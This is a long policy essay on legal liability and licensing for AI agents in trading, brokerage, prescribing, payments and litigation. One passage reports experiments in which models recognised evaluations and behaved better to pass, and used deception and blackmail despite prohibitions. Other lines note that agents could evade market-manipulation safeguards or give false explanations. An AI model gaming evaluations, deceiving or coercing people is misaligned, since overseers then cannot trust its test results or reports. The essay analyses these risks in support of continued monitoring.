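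The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* reports that Tom C.W. Lin, a law professor at Temple University, describes threats that are "too fast to stop" and "too opaque to understand". His argument about opacity is close to Bathaee's. His point about speed is that AI can make prices swing before financial institutions have time to prevent it. Speed also weakens a common way of proving recklessness, which is to show that someone saw the warning signs and carried on, because nobody has time to see them if the damage is over in seconds.

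Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale make the most general version of the argument in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They treat AI systems as agents that work for people and companies, create risks and have no intentions of their own. They argue that the law can either attribute to such a system the intention it would normally presume in a person who acted the same way, or apply an objective standard such as reasonable care. Either way, the people and companies behind the system are responsible. Their guiding principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

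That principle is hard to dispute, but attributing intent to an AI system would change the law more than it seems to. When a court infers a trader's intent from a pattern of orders, the trader can rebut the inference with evidence of what they were trying to do. A firm can't produce such evidence for a system that has no intentions. In practice, the court would be judging the pattern alone, which amounts to an effects test.

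Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, thinks that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" can mislead lawyers about how well existing liability rules fit AI. In Kim's view, harm comes from how people apply the technology, and the main difficulty is that many people contribute to it. A trading loss might trace back to the model's developer, the firm that connected it to an exchange, the manager who set its limits and the customer who chose its goal. Kim is writing about tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, where carelessness is often enough for liability. The argument therefore doesn't solve the problem of applying an offence like spoofing, which requires intent. But it does weaken the claim that no human is at fault, because a court can examine a firm's choice to give a program a live trading account and no goal except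 profit.

Today's agents are also somewhat easier to investigate than the networks Bathaee had in mind, because many write out their plans in English and log the tools they use. But a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its answer.

### Proposals for replacing intent

Congress has considered one version of this idea. In December 2023 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, or FAIRR Act, which would have made people who deploy AI liable for its securities violations. The scholars' own proposals keep different amounts of fault:

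| Proposal | Who pays | For what | What the regulator or claimant must prove | Defence or relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRR Act | Whoever deploys the AI | The AI's violations of federal securities law | The violation, without scienter | The deployer took reasonable steps to prevent it |
| Bathaee | The AI's creator or user | Harm from the AI's decisions | Intent if a human supervises a transparent system, negligence if the system acts alone, and fault of neither kind in the most dangerous settings | Reasonable care, except in the most dangerous settings |
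| Yadav | The trader, then the exchanges if the trader can't pay | Losses from market disruption | For the exchanges' share, that the disruption traces back to trading on an exchange | None based on the exchange's care |
| Lin | Brokerages, asset managers and similar firms | Financial misconduct involving AI | The violation, as now | A lower penalty for firms that tried to prevent it |
| Ayres and Balkin | The people and companies behind the AI | Harm from conduct below the standard | That the conduct fell short of an objective standard | Meeting the standard |

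The FAIRR Act lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Rauterberg, whose research partly inspired it, points out that it looked like strict liability but was close to negligence, because deployers could defend themselves by showing they "took reasonable steps". The bill also would not have covered spoofing on futures markets, because its liability clause would have been part of the securities laws, and Congress regulates futures under a different statute.

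When a Robinhood customer connects an agent to a brokerage account, it is also unclear whether the customer, the broker or the developer deploys it. If the customer does, then under the bill a person who typed one sentence into an app would have had to show what they did to prevent market manipulation.

Rauterberg, who studied trading programs with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, favours a broader change in which regulators would rely less on severe punishment after the event and more on supervision and lighter sanctions. Severe punishment demands a correspondingly high standard of proof, whereas the lighter sanctions would apply to trading that damages the market, whatever the trader intended. A firm whose program repeatedly distorted prices might pay a modest penalty without anyone having to accuse it of fraud. The proposal is a general direction for policy, and the hard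 part of turning it into a rule would be deciding how much distortion is too much.

In European scholarship, Azzutti's *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024) proposes defining manipulation by the harm it does, with separate criminal and administrative liability. An earlier paper by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, argues that liability after the event isn't enough and that regulators also need rules that apply beforehand, in proportion to the risk of each use. Both works would impose special requirements on AI trading, unlike the supervisors' technology-neutral approach.

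Lin's proposal doesn't really close the gap Lin describes. Tougher penalties for AI misconduct give firms a reason to invest in prevention, and leniency rewards firms that do. But if the violation still requires scienter and nobody had it, regulators have nothing to penalise. The Regulatory Review also reports the objection that making policy through individual enforcement cases leaves firms uncertain and can lead to different penalties for the same violation. Lin accepts that regulators should publish clear guidance alongside the penalties.

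Pure strict liability for deployers would be simpler than any of these. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for something similar for high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. The European Commission instead proposed a fault-based directive, which it abandoned in 2025. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so a client could not use it to recover savings that an AI agent had lost.

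### Whether strict liability would deter the right things

Neither Yadav nor Bathaee supports strict liability as the general rule. Both argue that a firm can't guard against errors it can't foresee. Yadav compares a trading firm with a toy manufacturer that expects 5% of its toys to be defective. The manufacturer can track the toys and set money aside for claims, but the trading firm has no such figure. Bathaee adds that large companies might accept the risk of ruinous liability while new ones stayed out of the market, so fewer companies would control AI.

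The argument about foresight seems overstated. A firm can respond to the risk of errors without predicting any particular one, by lowering the agent's trading limits, using it in fewer markets or leaving it switched off. Motor insurers don't know which customers will crash, but they have long records of how often customers do. Firms have only short records for new agents, though testing and small pilots can add to them.

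Yadav's objection about compensation is stronger. If an error spreads through connected markets, the losses to others may be far larger than the firm can pay, which changes how much risk the firm will take. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital ran for about half an hour and nearly bankrupted it. During that time three exchanges handled 4.4 million more trades than on the day before.

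Suppose a firm with $100 million in capital can run either a simple program that safely earns $2 million a year or a complex one that earns $6 million but has a 1% chance each year of costing other traders $1 billion, an average of $10 million a year. Under strict liability, the firm would choose the simple program if it had to pay for all of that harm. But it can't lose more than its $100 million, so its own expected cost is only $1 million a year, and the complex program still earns it $5 million on average. A negligence rule would make the complex program even more attractive, because the firm would pay nothing if it ran the program with reasonable care. Strict liability therefore gives this firm a stronger incentive to be careful than negligence does, but only a tenth of the incentive it needs.

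Yadav therefore turns to the exchanges, which see trouble early and can halt trading. Through a shared market disruption fund, they would pay what the trader couldn't. Yadav accepts strict liability for exchanges because they can control the spread of an error better than any single trader. Careful traders might end up paying for reckless ones through higher fees. A shared fund might also make each exchange less vigilant, although Yadav expects exchanges to put pressure on one another because they would all share the cost.

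Bathaee and Yadav reach nearly opposite conclusions about the same markets. Bathaee would hold the user of an autonomous, opaque system liable without fault when the system operates in a highly interconnected market, because the user chose to take the risk. Yadav thinks traders in such markets are the people least able to predict the harm or pay for it. Both can be right, since Bathaee is mostly concerned with who deserves to bear the loss, and Yadav with who can prevent it and afford it.

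Much of this matters less outside fast trading. A brokerage agent that recommends unsuitable funds harms one client at a time, and a reasonably capitalised firm can usually pay compensation. The harm is difficult to define, though, because a good recommendation can still lose money. A broker that had to pay for every loss would be insuring its clients against market losses.

### Blameless firms and aggressive traders

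Strict liability can make a firm pay even when it did nothing wrong, which is easier to accept for compensation than for punishment. Employers are already liable for wrongs their staff commit at work. Bathaee traces this rule back to the tavern owner who was liable when a servant sold bad wine, and courts later extended it to deliberate wrongs. But an employer's liability for an employee's fraud depends on the employee's intent, and an AI agent has no intent. The analogy with employees is therefore a good reason to make the firm pay compensation, but it doesn't establish the intent that an offence requires.

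Punishing a blameless person is much harder to defend. The public understands a prison sentence or a ban from the industry to mean that someone behaved badly, and these penalties lose that meaning if careful people receive them too. Most of these proposals can avoid the problem by still requiring proof of intent for the gravest penalties and dropping that requirement only for compensation and modest fines.

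The most difficult objection is that intent can determine whether a trade is wrongful at all, not only how much the trader is to blame. A pension fund that sells a large block of shares pushes the price down, and other investors may lose money. Nobody thinks the fund has manipulated the market, because it only wanted to sell. In *SEC v. Masri* (2007), a federal court accepted that ordinary buying or selling can become manipulation if the trader intends to move the price artificially and has no legitimate economic reason for the trade.

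If Congress simply removed scienter, as the FAIRR Act would have done for AI, it could be unclear what the law still prohibited. Regulators might treat any large price movement as suspect, and firms might then trade less, making it harder for everyone else to buy and sell. A workable effects rule therefore needs its own description of the harm, such as a pattern of orders that moves prices and has no plausible economic purpose. Azzutti's harm-based definition attempts to provide one. Rauterberg's lighter sanctions would also help, because a regulator can tolerate some mistakes about aggressive trading if the penalty is a small fine.

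### Negligence as a middle course

Negligence is the obvious compromise, and both the FAIRR Act and most of Bathaee's scheme adopt it. A regulator doesn't have to prove a guilty mind, and a firm can protect itself by testing the agent, restricting what it can do and monitoring it. In Bathaee's version, using a system that nobody understands can itself be evidence of carelessness, so a firm couldn't expect to win by saying that it can't explain the agent's decision.

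Yadav objects mainly that a negligence standard leaves the victims of reasonable mistakes without compensation. She cites a study that counted 18,520 sudden price spikes and crashes between 2006 and 2011, each lasting about a second and a half. Careful firms may have caused some of them. A stricter standard of care would make more firms liable, but regulators lack the staff to pursue them all. They would probably pick the most damaging cases, so a firm's punishment would depend partly on luck.

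When nobody can explain why an agent acted as it did, the burden of proof may matter more than the liability standard. The FAIRR Act put that burden on the deployer through its reasonable-steps defence, whereas the UK's duty of responsibility leaves it with the FCA. Shifting the burden onto a firm seems fairer than shifting it onto a manager whose career is at stake, since the firm chose the system and holds its logs and test results. Shifting it onto a retail customer seems least fair, because the customer may not have chosen the system or have access to those records.

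A negligence offence could also let deliberate wrongdoers avoid a fraud charge by admitting only that they deployed a program carelessly. Yadav observes that trading firms know far more about their programs than regulators do, and can use that knowledge to bargain a fraud case down to a lesser violation. Regulators could make this less tempting by setting the penalty for careless deployment high enough to remove the profit, whatever the firm says it intended.

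## The view that the AI agent itself should be licensed and bound

Supervisors, and the scholars who would drop the intent requirement, apply the rules to a person or company behind the AI agent. Some lawyers and policymakers would apply at least a few rules to the agent itself. A court can't fine or imprison software, but AI agents can now read a rule and act on it, and their makers can test whether they do so before anyone relies on them. The human behind an agent may also be too slow to review its actions. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that human review of automated actions is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading, according to Adoni.

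The mildest proposals would only give an agent an identity that a bank can check. The most radical would make it a legal person.

### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal acts, at least where the stakes are high. They use the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that would break the law to serve its user. A law-following agent would refuse illegal requests and would also reject illegal shortcuts it found by itself. If the brokerage told it to raise commission income, the agent could look for new clients but would not make needless trades in existing clients' accounts to generate fees.

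The law currently imposes duties only on persons, so strictly speaking there is no law for an AI agent to follow. The article therefore proposes a new category, the "legal actor", an entity whose acts the law treats as its own and which has duties but need not have any rights. The law already does the reverse with young children, protecting them while expecting very little of them. The article also describes a hypothetical knife that could detect when someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, and suggests that it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

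O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, gives several reasons for giving AI agents legal duties of their own instead of using the simpler test of whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. An agent may deal with hundreds of people at once or delegate work to copies of itself, and no human does anything comparable. The test also doesn't work for new rules that apply only to AI. And an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee committed one, so a court that wanted to hold a brokerage liable as its agent's employer would need a duty that the agent itself had broken.

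Many duties depend on a mental state, and the article suggests several ways to apply them to an AI agent. A court could infer what an agent "knew" from the information it had received, and what it "intended" from its instructions and written reasoning. Alternatively, designers could ignore the mental element and prevent the agent from committing the prohibited act. In the article's example, a person commits a deceptive business practice only if they know a statement is false or are reckless about whether it is. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain someone's property complies with that law regardless of its mental state, if it has one.

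Forbidding the outward act works well for false statements but badly for spoofing, because the agent would have to stop cancelling orders altogether. Its designers would instead need to forbid it from placing orders it already plans to cancel, which requires finding out what it plans.

People would have duties alongside the agent's. The law might require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make anyone who deploys a lawless agent strictly liable. For the riskiest uses, an agent might have to reach a minimum test score before deployment. The article argues for such requirements most confidently for government agents, because legal immunities often protect officials from being sued. It expresses uncertainty about what private companies should have to do in advance, so a compulsory test for brokerage agents would go further than the article does. A milder option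 in the article is to make developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they follow them.

An agent that obeyed every existing law could still do harm, because those laws were written for humans. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that large numbers of agents could learn to evade the safeguards against market manipulation. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, adds that an agent trained on the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one trained on its spirit needs the kind of moral judgement that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. The problem is worse in finance than in most fields because so many financial rules are broad standards, such as "act with integrity", that an agent can't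 comply with by matching words.

### Legal personhood

The Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, has discussed a bigger step in its paper *AI and the Law* (2025), which raises the "perhaps radical" option of making some AI systems legal persons. Legislatures can choose which rights and obligations a legal person has, which is why a company's differ from a human's. The paper notes that some legal systems have given a form of legal personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

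The Commission gives three reasons for granting AI systems personhood. It could fill gaps where no human or company is responsible for what a system did. It could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability. It might even give the systems themselves a reason to behave safely, if they could be liable. However, developers might use AI systems as "liability shields", and arranging for a system to hold enough money to pay claims would be complicated.

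Separating developers from liability also shields them from it, so much depends on how much money the AI system would have to hold. A developer who could put a trading agent into a legal person with £1,000 in its account would have a strong incentive to do so. English law already controls this risk for companies by requiring them, in return for limited liability, to register, name their directors and the people who control them, and file annual accounts. The Commission expects that AI systems with owners would need similar rules.

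The Law Commission doesn't propose granting AI legal personality now. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, it concluded that no current system is clearly advanced enough, though the option is "likely increasingly to be considered". It also left open which systems would qualify. A spam filter clearly shouldn't. Academics have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as tests, but at least the last two are very hard to measure.

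O'Keefe and colleagues take no position on personhood and think duties can work without it, but some scholars doubt that. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that participants argued a court couldn't fairly decide whether an agent had broken a duty unless the agent had some rights, such as to a lawyer and an appeal. The *Proceedings* supports this view but says an agent would still need far fewer rights than most legal persons have. When a firm runs the agent, the simplest answer may be to give those rights to the firm, which has the money and motive to contest the case.

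### Utah's licence in stages

Professions rarely let a newcomer work alone on the first day. A junior doctor treats patients under supervision, and the supervision loosens as the doctor gains experience. Utah is trying something similar with AI. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state has authorised an AI system from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and its supervision has three stages:

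| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

In Mills's terms, the physician starts as an approver and becomes an observer. The one-year pilot that Sunil describes in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) follows an earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. In the Doctronic pilot, a physician had to verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% of those after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

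The number of patients in each stage limits how much can be learned about the AI's safety. If the AI makes no serious mistake with its first 100 patients, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3%. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that nobody changes the AI. Error rates near these limits may be acceptable for acne cream, but they would be alarming for a drug that can kill.

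A regulator could put the brokerage agent through the same stages, with a qualified adviser approving its first 100 recommendations. The evidence would be weaker than for acne treatments, because a bad reaction to a treatment usually shows within weeks, while an unsuitable fund may look fine for years. Reviewing 500 recommendations made in a rising market would also reveal little about how the agent would advise in a crash.

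Utah's pilots are also less like a licence for the AI than they appear. The state uses a regulatory mitigation agreement, which temporarily adjusts how an existing rule applies to one product. The parties to the Doctronic agreement are the company, the state's AI office and the state's professional licensing division (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The AI isn't a party and has no duties under the agreement. The office also says that such an agreement is not an endorsement or approval of the technology.

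In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress that January, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The system would have to qualify as a professional, through authorisation under state law, and as a medical product, through clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The bill doesn't say who would be liable for a bad prescription. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. A 2023 version lapsed with the previous Congress, and this one will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

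### Payments without a human approver

Financial firms face this problem more immediately when an agent tries to move money. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must generally check the identity of a customer who starts an electronic payment, using at least two of three things: something only the customer knows, such as a password; something only the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the check must also be tied to the specific amount and payee.

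An agent has no fingerprint for a bank to check. A customer could give it their password and let it read the codes sent to their phone, but then the agent would be impersonating the customer, and the bank couldn't tell it from a thief. The customer may also lose the right to a refund if someone misuses the credentials.

Under UK law, a customer can consent to a series of payments instead of approving each one, as people do with direct debits. Some banking apps offer variable recurring payments, in which the customer approves a limit once and can cancel at any time. But these arrangements normally name the payee in advance, which isn't possible while an agent is still looking for a better savings account. Mills finds that the payments rulebook "was written with a human approver" in mind. Mills also finds that open banking, the system that lets other companies' apps use a customer's bank account,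 has a consent model that can't accommodate an agent acting over days or weeks.

Mills's fifth recommendation is that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for agents, covering their identity, authority, control and liability. The UK has no definition of an agent's identity and no register of the companies that operate agents. According to the review's annex, customers should be able to give an agent limited, revocable consent that firms can verify in real time without asking the customer again.

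Suppose a customer wants an agent to keep their savings in the best-paying account. A system of the kind Mills describes might work like this:

1. The customer proves their identity once, in the usual way, and signs a digital mandate. It lets the agent move up to £5,000 at a time between savings accounts in the customer's own name, until 30 June.
2. The agent receives an ID that links it to the customer and to the company that operates it.
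3. At three in the morning the agent finds a better rate, and sends the bank its ID, the mandate and a request to transfer £4,000.
4. The bank checks that the ID and mandate are genuine, that the customer hasn't withdrawn the mandate, and that the transfer is within its limits.
5. The bank makes the transfer and records which agent asked for it and under which mandate.

The customer still approves the mandate, but not each payment. A request for £8,000 would fail, and so would any request made after the customer had cancelled. Keeping records matters as much as checking requests. Addleshaw Goddard advises firms to prepare audit systems that also capture the data the agent relied on, its instructions or reasoning, and any later challenge. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer who spoke to Adoni, expects the first issue in many disputes to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, including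 which version of the agent acted.

A mandate shows that the customer allowed a transfer, but not that the transfer was a good idea. It also doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. Mills expects that if a bank can't allocate liability for a third party's agent, it will rationally ask the customer to confirm each step, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

Mills would prefer to develop the standards through open finance, which extends open banking to products such as savings and investments, but accepts that agents may spread before that work is finished. Mastercard and Visa are already piloting agent payments, Stripe and OpenAI have built a protocol for agents to buy from businesses, and Alipay's system in China processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week in February. The private identity systems don't work with one another, so an agent whose authority a customer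 cancels on one platform may still have it on another.

An agent ID in Mills's sense is more like a number plate than a driving licence, because it identifies who is behind the agent but doesn't show whether the agent is competent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an ID could also certify a minimum score on tests of law-following. Government agents could then refuse to deal with any agent without such an ID, and banks could presumably do the same.

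### An agent with nothing to lose

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a duty addressed to an AI agent can be effective even if no penalty can hurt the agent, because punishment is only one way to get compliance. Speed bumps slow drivers down without fining anyone, and developers can likewise build obedience into an agent.

That reply depends on how well the training methods work. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves accept that agents won't follow the law by default. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which capable models recognised they were being evaluated and behaved better to pass, and others in which models used deception and blackmail despite explicit prohibitions. An agent could therefore show "performative compliance", following the law during the licensing test and breaking it afterwards. A human candidate can also fake good character, but has something to lose if caught. Hernandez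 Delgado therefore wants monitoring and restrictions to continue after deployment, which resembles Utah's weekly sample much more than a one-off exam.

Compensation is easier to arrange. Hernandez Delgado points out that Spanish law lets claimants sue some entities that aren't legal persons, including investment funds, and that a British authorised unit trust holds its own pool of assets without being a company. An agent could have a similar ring-fenced fund to pay fines and damages. But a unit trust has a manager and a trustee, both regulated firms, and anyone who sues or sanctions the trust does so through them. The comparison therefore supports giving each agent a fund and a firm that answers for the agent. Payments from the fund would also influence whoever had to refill it, not the agent.

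### What the licence would cover

A licence for a human adviser covers one person, who will be recognisably the same person next year. The scope of a licence for an agent is much less clear. *AI Agents are not ready* notes that an agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the one that runs it, the developer who built the application, the suppliers of its tools and data, and the user. Changing any of these could change what the agent does.

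One solution is to license the whole configuration and review it again after a material change, as Hernandez Delgado proposes for retraining and jumps in capability. Frequent updates could make this very slow. If Nolla's AI saw 50 patients a week and its model changed every week, a rule that restarted its patient count with each change would keep it in the first stage forever. US medical device law partly solves this problem by letting manufacturers get advance approval for specified kinds of update and the tests each must pass. A financial regulator could do the same for routine updates and require a full review for all others.

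Licensing an agent is also difficult because it can run as many copies. Suspending its licence, unlike suspending a human adviser's, would stop every copy at once, perhaps while they were managing a million people's savings, so regulators might hesitate to do it. On the other hand, a mistake by one copy is evidence about all of them, so supervisors could find and fix a fault far faster than they could retrain a million advisers. The law would still need rules on which copies count as the same actor, which O'Keefe lists among the doctrines that courts would have to develop.

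### Whether a licence would let the firm off

The objection that probably worries regulators most is that firms would use an agent's licence to avoid responsibility. Participants in the workshop on law-following AI repeatedly warned that treating agents as legal actors could deflect attention from their developers. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* takes the opposite approach to licensing, arguing that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review.

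O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the agent's duties would be in addition to those of people and firms. The people who build and use agents would have to make sure the agents follow the law, and if courts treated firms as employers, an agent's breach would make the firm liable more often. This is convincing for formal liability, but there is a practical risk for rules that depend on reasonable care. If the FCA accused a senior manager at the brokerage of not taking reasonable steps, the manager would point out that the state had tested and licensed the agent, and the FCA would find it awkward to argue that relying on a licence was unreasonable.

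Legislators can limit this by stating that a licence is no defence for the firm. A brokerage already can't escape liability for a human adviser's bad advice by showing that the adviser passed every exam. With the same rule for AI agents, licensing them would add a check before deployment without removing anyone's responsibility.

Licensing agents would help most when no regulated firm is giving the advice or choosing the trades, as when a Robinhood customer connects an agent and leaves it to trade overnight. Requiring brokers to accept only agents with a certified record of refusing manipulative trades would place a safeguard on the agent, which makes the trading decisions. Legislators would also have to decide who is responsible if a certified agent still manipulates the market, and the developer is unlikely to accept responsibility voluntarily.

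## The view that some acts should stay with a human

Some lawyers and regulators think good performance should not be enough to license an AI agent for certain acts, such as conducting a lawsuit or signing an audit report, because they believe clients and the public are entitled to a human who takes responsibility for the work. Most professional rules make a person answerable for the act and also require them to take some part in it. Making someone answerable for an agent's work is much easier than making their review of it effective.

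### What the human is there to do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020) made an early case for keeping a human in the loop. They argued that someone inside the firm should have to inspect its AI systems, because regulators do not have the staff or expertise to inspect every system from outside.

Regulators would extend regimes like the UK's Senior Managers Regime so that a named manager had to investigate an AI system before the firm used it and be able to explain it while it was in use. The manager would not have to approve each act. The firm would also have to be able to switch the system off and keep operating without it. A committee of independent experts could advise the manager, who would remain responsible.

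One objection is that managers can't control a system that regulators can't understand. Zetzsche and colleagues reply that managers whose pay and careers depend on the system have a strong reason to find out what it does, and to turn it off if they can't. They admit that the threat to their pay and careers could also scare careful people away and leave the job to reckless ones. Their standard of explanation looks too strict for current technology. A manager would have to explain the system in enough detail for someone to rebuild its code, which a brokerage could not do if its agent runs on a supplier's language model.

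This argument is about controlling AI, but clients may have their own reasons for wanting a human. Suppose a recently widowed client tells the brokerage's agent that she wants all her savings in a high-yield bond fund, and her answers to the standard questions support that choice. A good human adviser might notice that she is repeating a relative's opinion and suggest that she wait a month, but an agent might notice too. In 2020, Zetzsche and colleagues reasonably doubted that software could apply deliberately vague legal words such as "fair" and "adequate". Current models handle such words far better, so the argument that these acts need human judgement gets weaker with each generation.

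The arguments that a human can be questioned and held responsible depend less on how capable the agent is. A client, regulator or judge can ask a human adviser why they recommended a fund, and an adviser who lies about it risks their career. An agent risks nothing by answering falsely, and it can give a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with why it made the recommendation.

A human who feels responsible may also refuse to do what the firm wants. Solicitors owe duties to the court as well as the client, and auditors work for investors who never meet them, so both sometimes have to refuse the people who pay them. A law-following agent of the kind O'Keefe and colleagues propose would also refuse. But the firm could then try a different model without anyone outside hearing about it, whereas an employee who refuses can resign and tell the regulator why.

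### Who conducts a lawsuit in England

Anyone, including a company with a chatbot, may give ordinary legal advice in England and Wales without a licence. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities, including speaking for a client in court and the conduct of litigation. Insurance Day's *Implications of the Mazur appeal on the conduct of litigation* (2026) explains that only an authorised or exempt person may "carry on" a reserved activity, and that anyone else who does so commits a crime.

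The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm to recover unpaid fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, and that firm left the case to an employee who was not authorised to conduct litigation. In September 2025 the High Court held that such employees could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Many law firms and law centres had to reorganise quickly because they had relied on experienced but unauthorised staff to run routine cases.

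The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 31 March 2026. Miller and Nelson (2026) describe the ruling in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others*. They acted for the legal executives' institute, which brought the appeal and won. The court held that "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as starting a claim, and that to "carry on" that conduct means to direct and control the tasks and take responsibility for them. Unauthorised staff may therefore perform any of the tasks, provided an authorised individual keeps responsibility and supervises them properly. Some steps will need approval in advance, but in routine work it may be enough for the solicitor to meet staff regularly and sample their work.

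The judges were considering human staff, but their reading also fits an AI agent. The agent would perform the tasks while the solicitor carried on the litigation, so the rule would apply to the solicitor. In routine cases, the solicitor could even be what Mills calls an observer.

If no solicitor is involved, the agent can neither obtain authorisation nor commit the offence, because the Act applies to persons, but the company that offers the agent could commit it. Miller and Nelson report that whether it does is a question of fact and degree, which depends on whether the unauthorised person takes responsibility for the litigation or only does mechanical or administrative work. The company is probably safe if it offers a general chatbot that helps people draft their own claims, but probably not if its service files the claim and runs the case for them.

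LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) notes that the court did not settle the meaning of "conduct of litigation" and left the details of supervision to regulators. The court later amended its judgment. According to Legal Futures, the Law Society then revised guidance that had indicated solicitors could commit the offence just by supervising inadequately.

In June the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) published new supervision guidance that runs to 24 pages, up from nine, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) highlights the regulator's warning that supervision structures on paper are not enough. Firms that want to supervise agents by sampling their work will presumably have to show that the samples are large enough to find mistakes.

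### The first AI-driven law firm

Garfield.Law, which the SRA authorised in spring 2025, uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Approval took eight months, according to the Law Gazette. The SRA checked how the firm would protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, and it imposed or relied on several limits:

- The system cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it.
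- It takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- The firm monitors its work, with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase.
- Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

Garfield also says that it won't advise on the merits of a case, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. The licence belongs to a company with a human in charge. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names the founder, Philip Young, as its head of legal practice. The Act requires an individual to hold that post, so an AI agent cannot hold it.

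Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports Young's argument that the High Court's decision in *Mazur* did not threaten Garfield, because its software is not a "person" and so cannot conduct litigation. That is right about the software, but the argument is not enough by itself because the company that runs the software is a person. Young had a better defence, which was that a solicitor checked every document before it went out. The appeal strengthened that defence, and may have meant that the law does not require a check of every document.

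The strongest argument against reserving this work for humans is the cost of hiring them. Legal Futures describes a television test in which Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which documents were whose, preferred the trainee's and thought a judge would have questions about Garfield's. A single test is weak evidence about quality. But without Garfield, a builder who would have to spend nearly a quarter of the debt on a human's paperwork may not claim at all.

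Clients had started more than 600 claims on Garfield's platform by this summer, and the firm said it had recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. In the firm's first reported win, a freelance consultant recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield prepared the case from the first letter to the trial bundle, including four witness statements. The case depended on an oral agreement, and the firm hired a human barrister to argue it.

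Young now doubts that the checking solicitor adds much. He told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that lawyers rarely change anything Garfield has done, and that human checking may soon add more risk than it removes. He may be right, but the low rate of changes is weak evidence, because lawyers would also change little if they had stopped reading the documents carefully. Garfield could test this by adding a few deliberate errors to the documents awaiting review and counting how many its lawyers catch.

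The SRA has since authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration. According to Thomas, it applies encoded rules where eligibility depends on objective criteria and flags matters such as a claimant's credibility for human input. In the same source, Sönke Lund of the International Bar Association warns that the system may fail to recognise that an exception applies. A human who sees only the flagged cases will not catch that mistake.

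### American lawyers and their software

American states ban the unauthorised practice of law, and most define legal practice more broadly than England defines its reserved legal activities. In many states, advising someone about their own legal position counts as practising law. The bans apply to people and companies, so the company behind an AI agent may break one even though the agent can't.

Texas narrowed such a ban within months of a court applying it to software. In 1999 a federal judge held that selling *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people fill in wills and contracts, was unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature then exempted software that "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeal court set the ruling aside. The exemption covers making and selling software, but it is unclear whether it would protect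 a company whose AI agent negotiated or filed documents for a customer.

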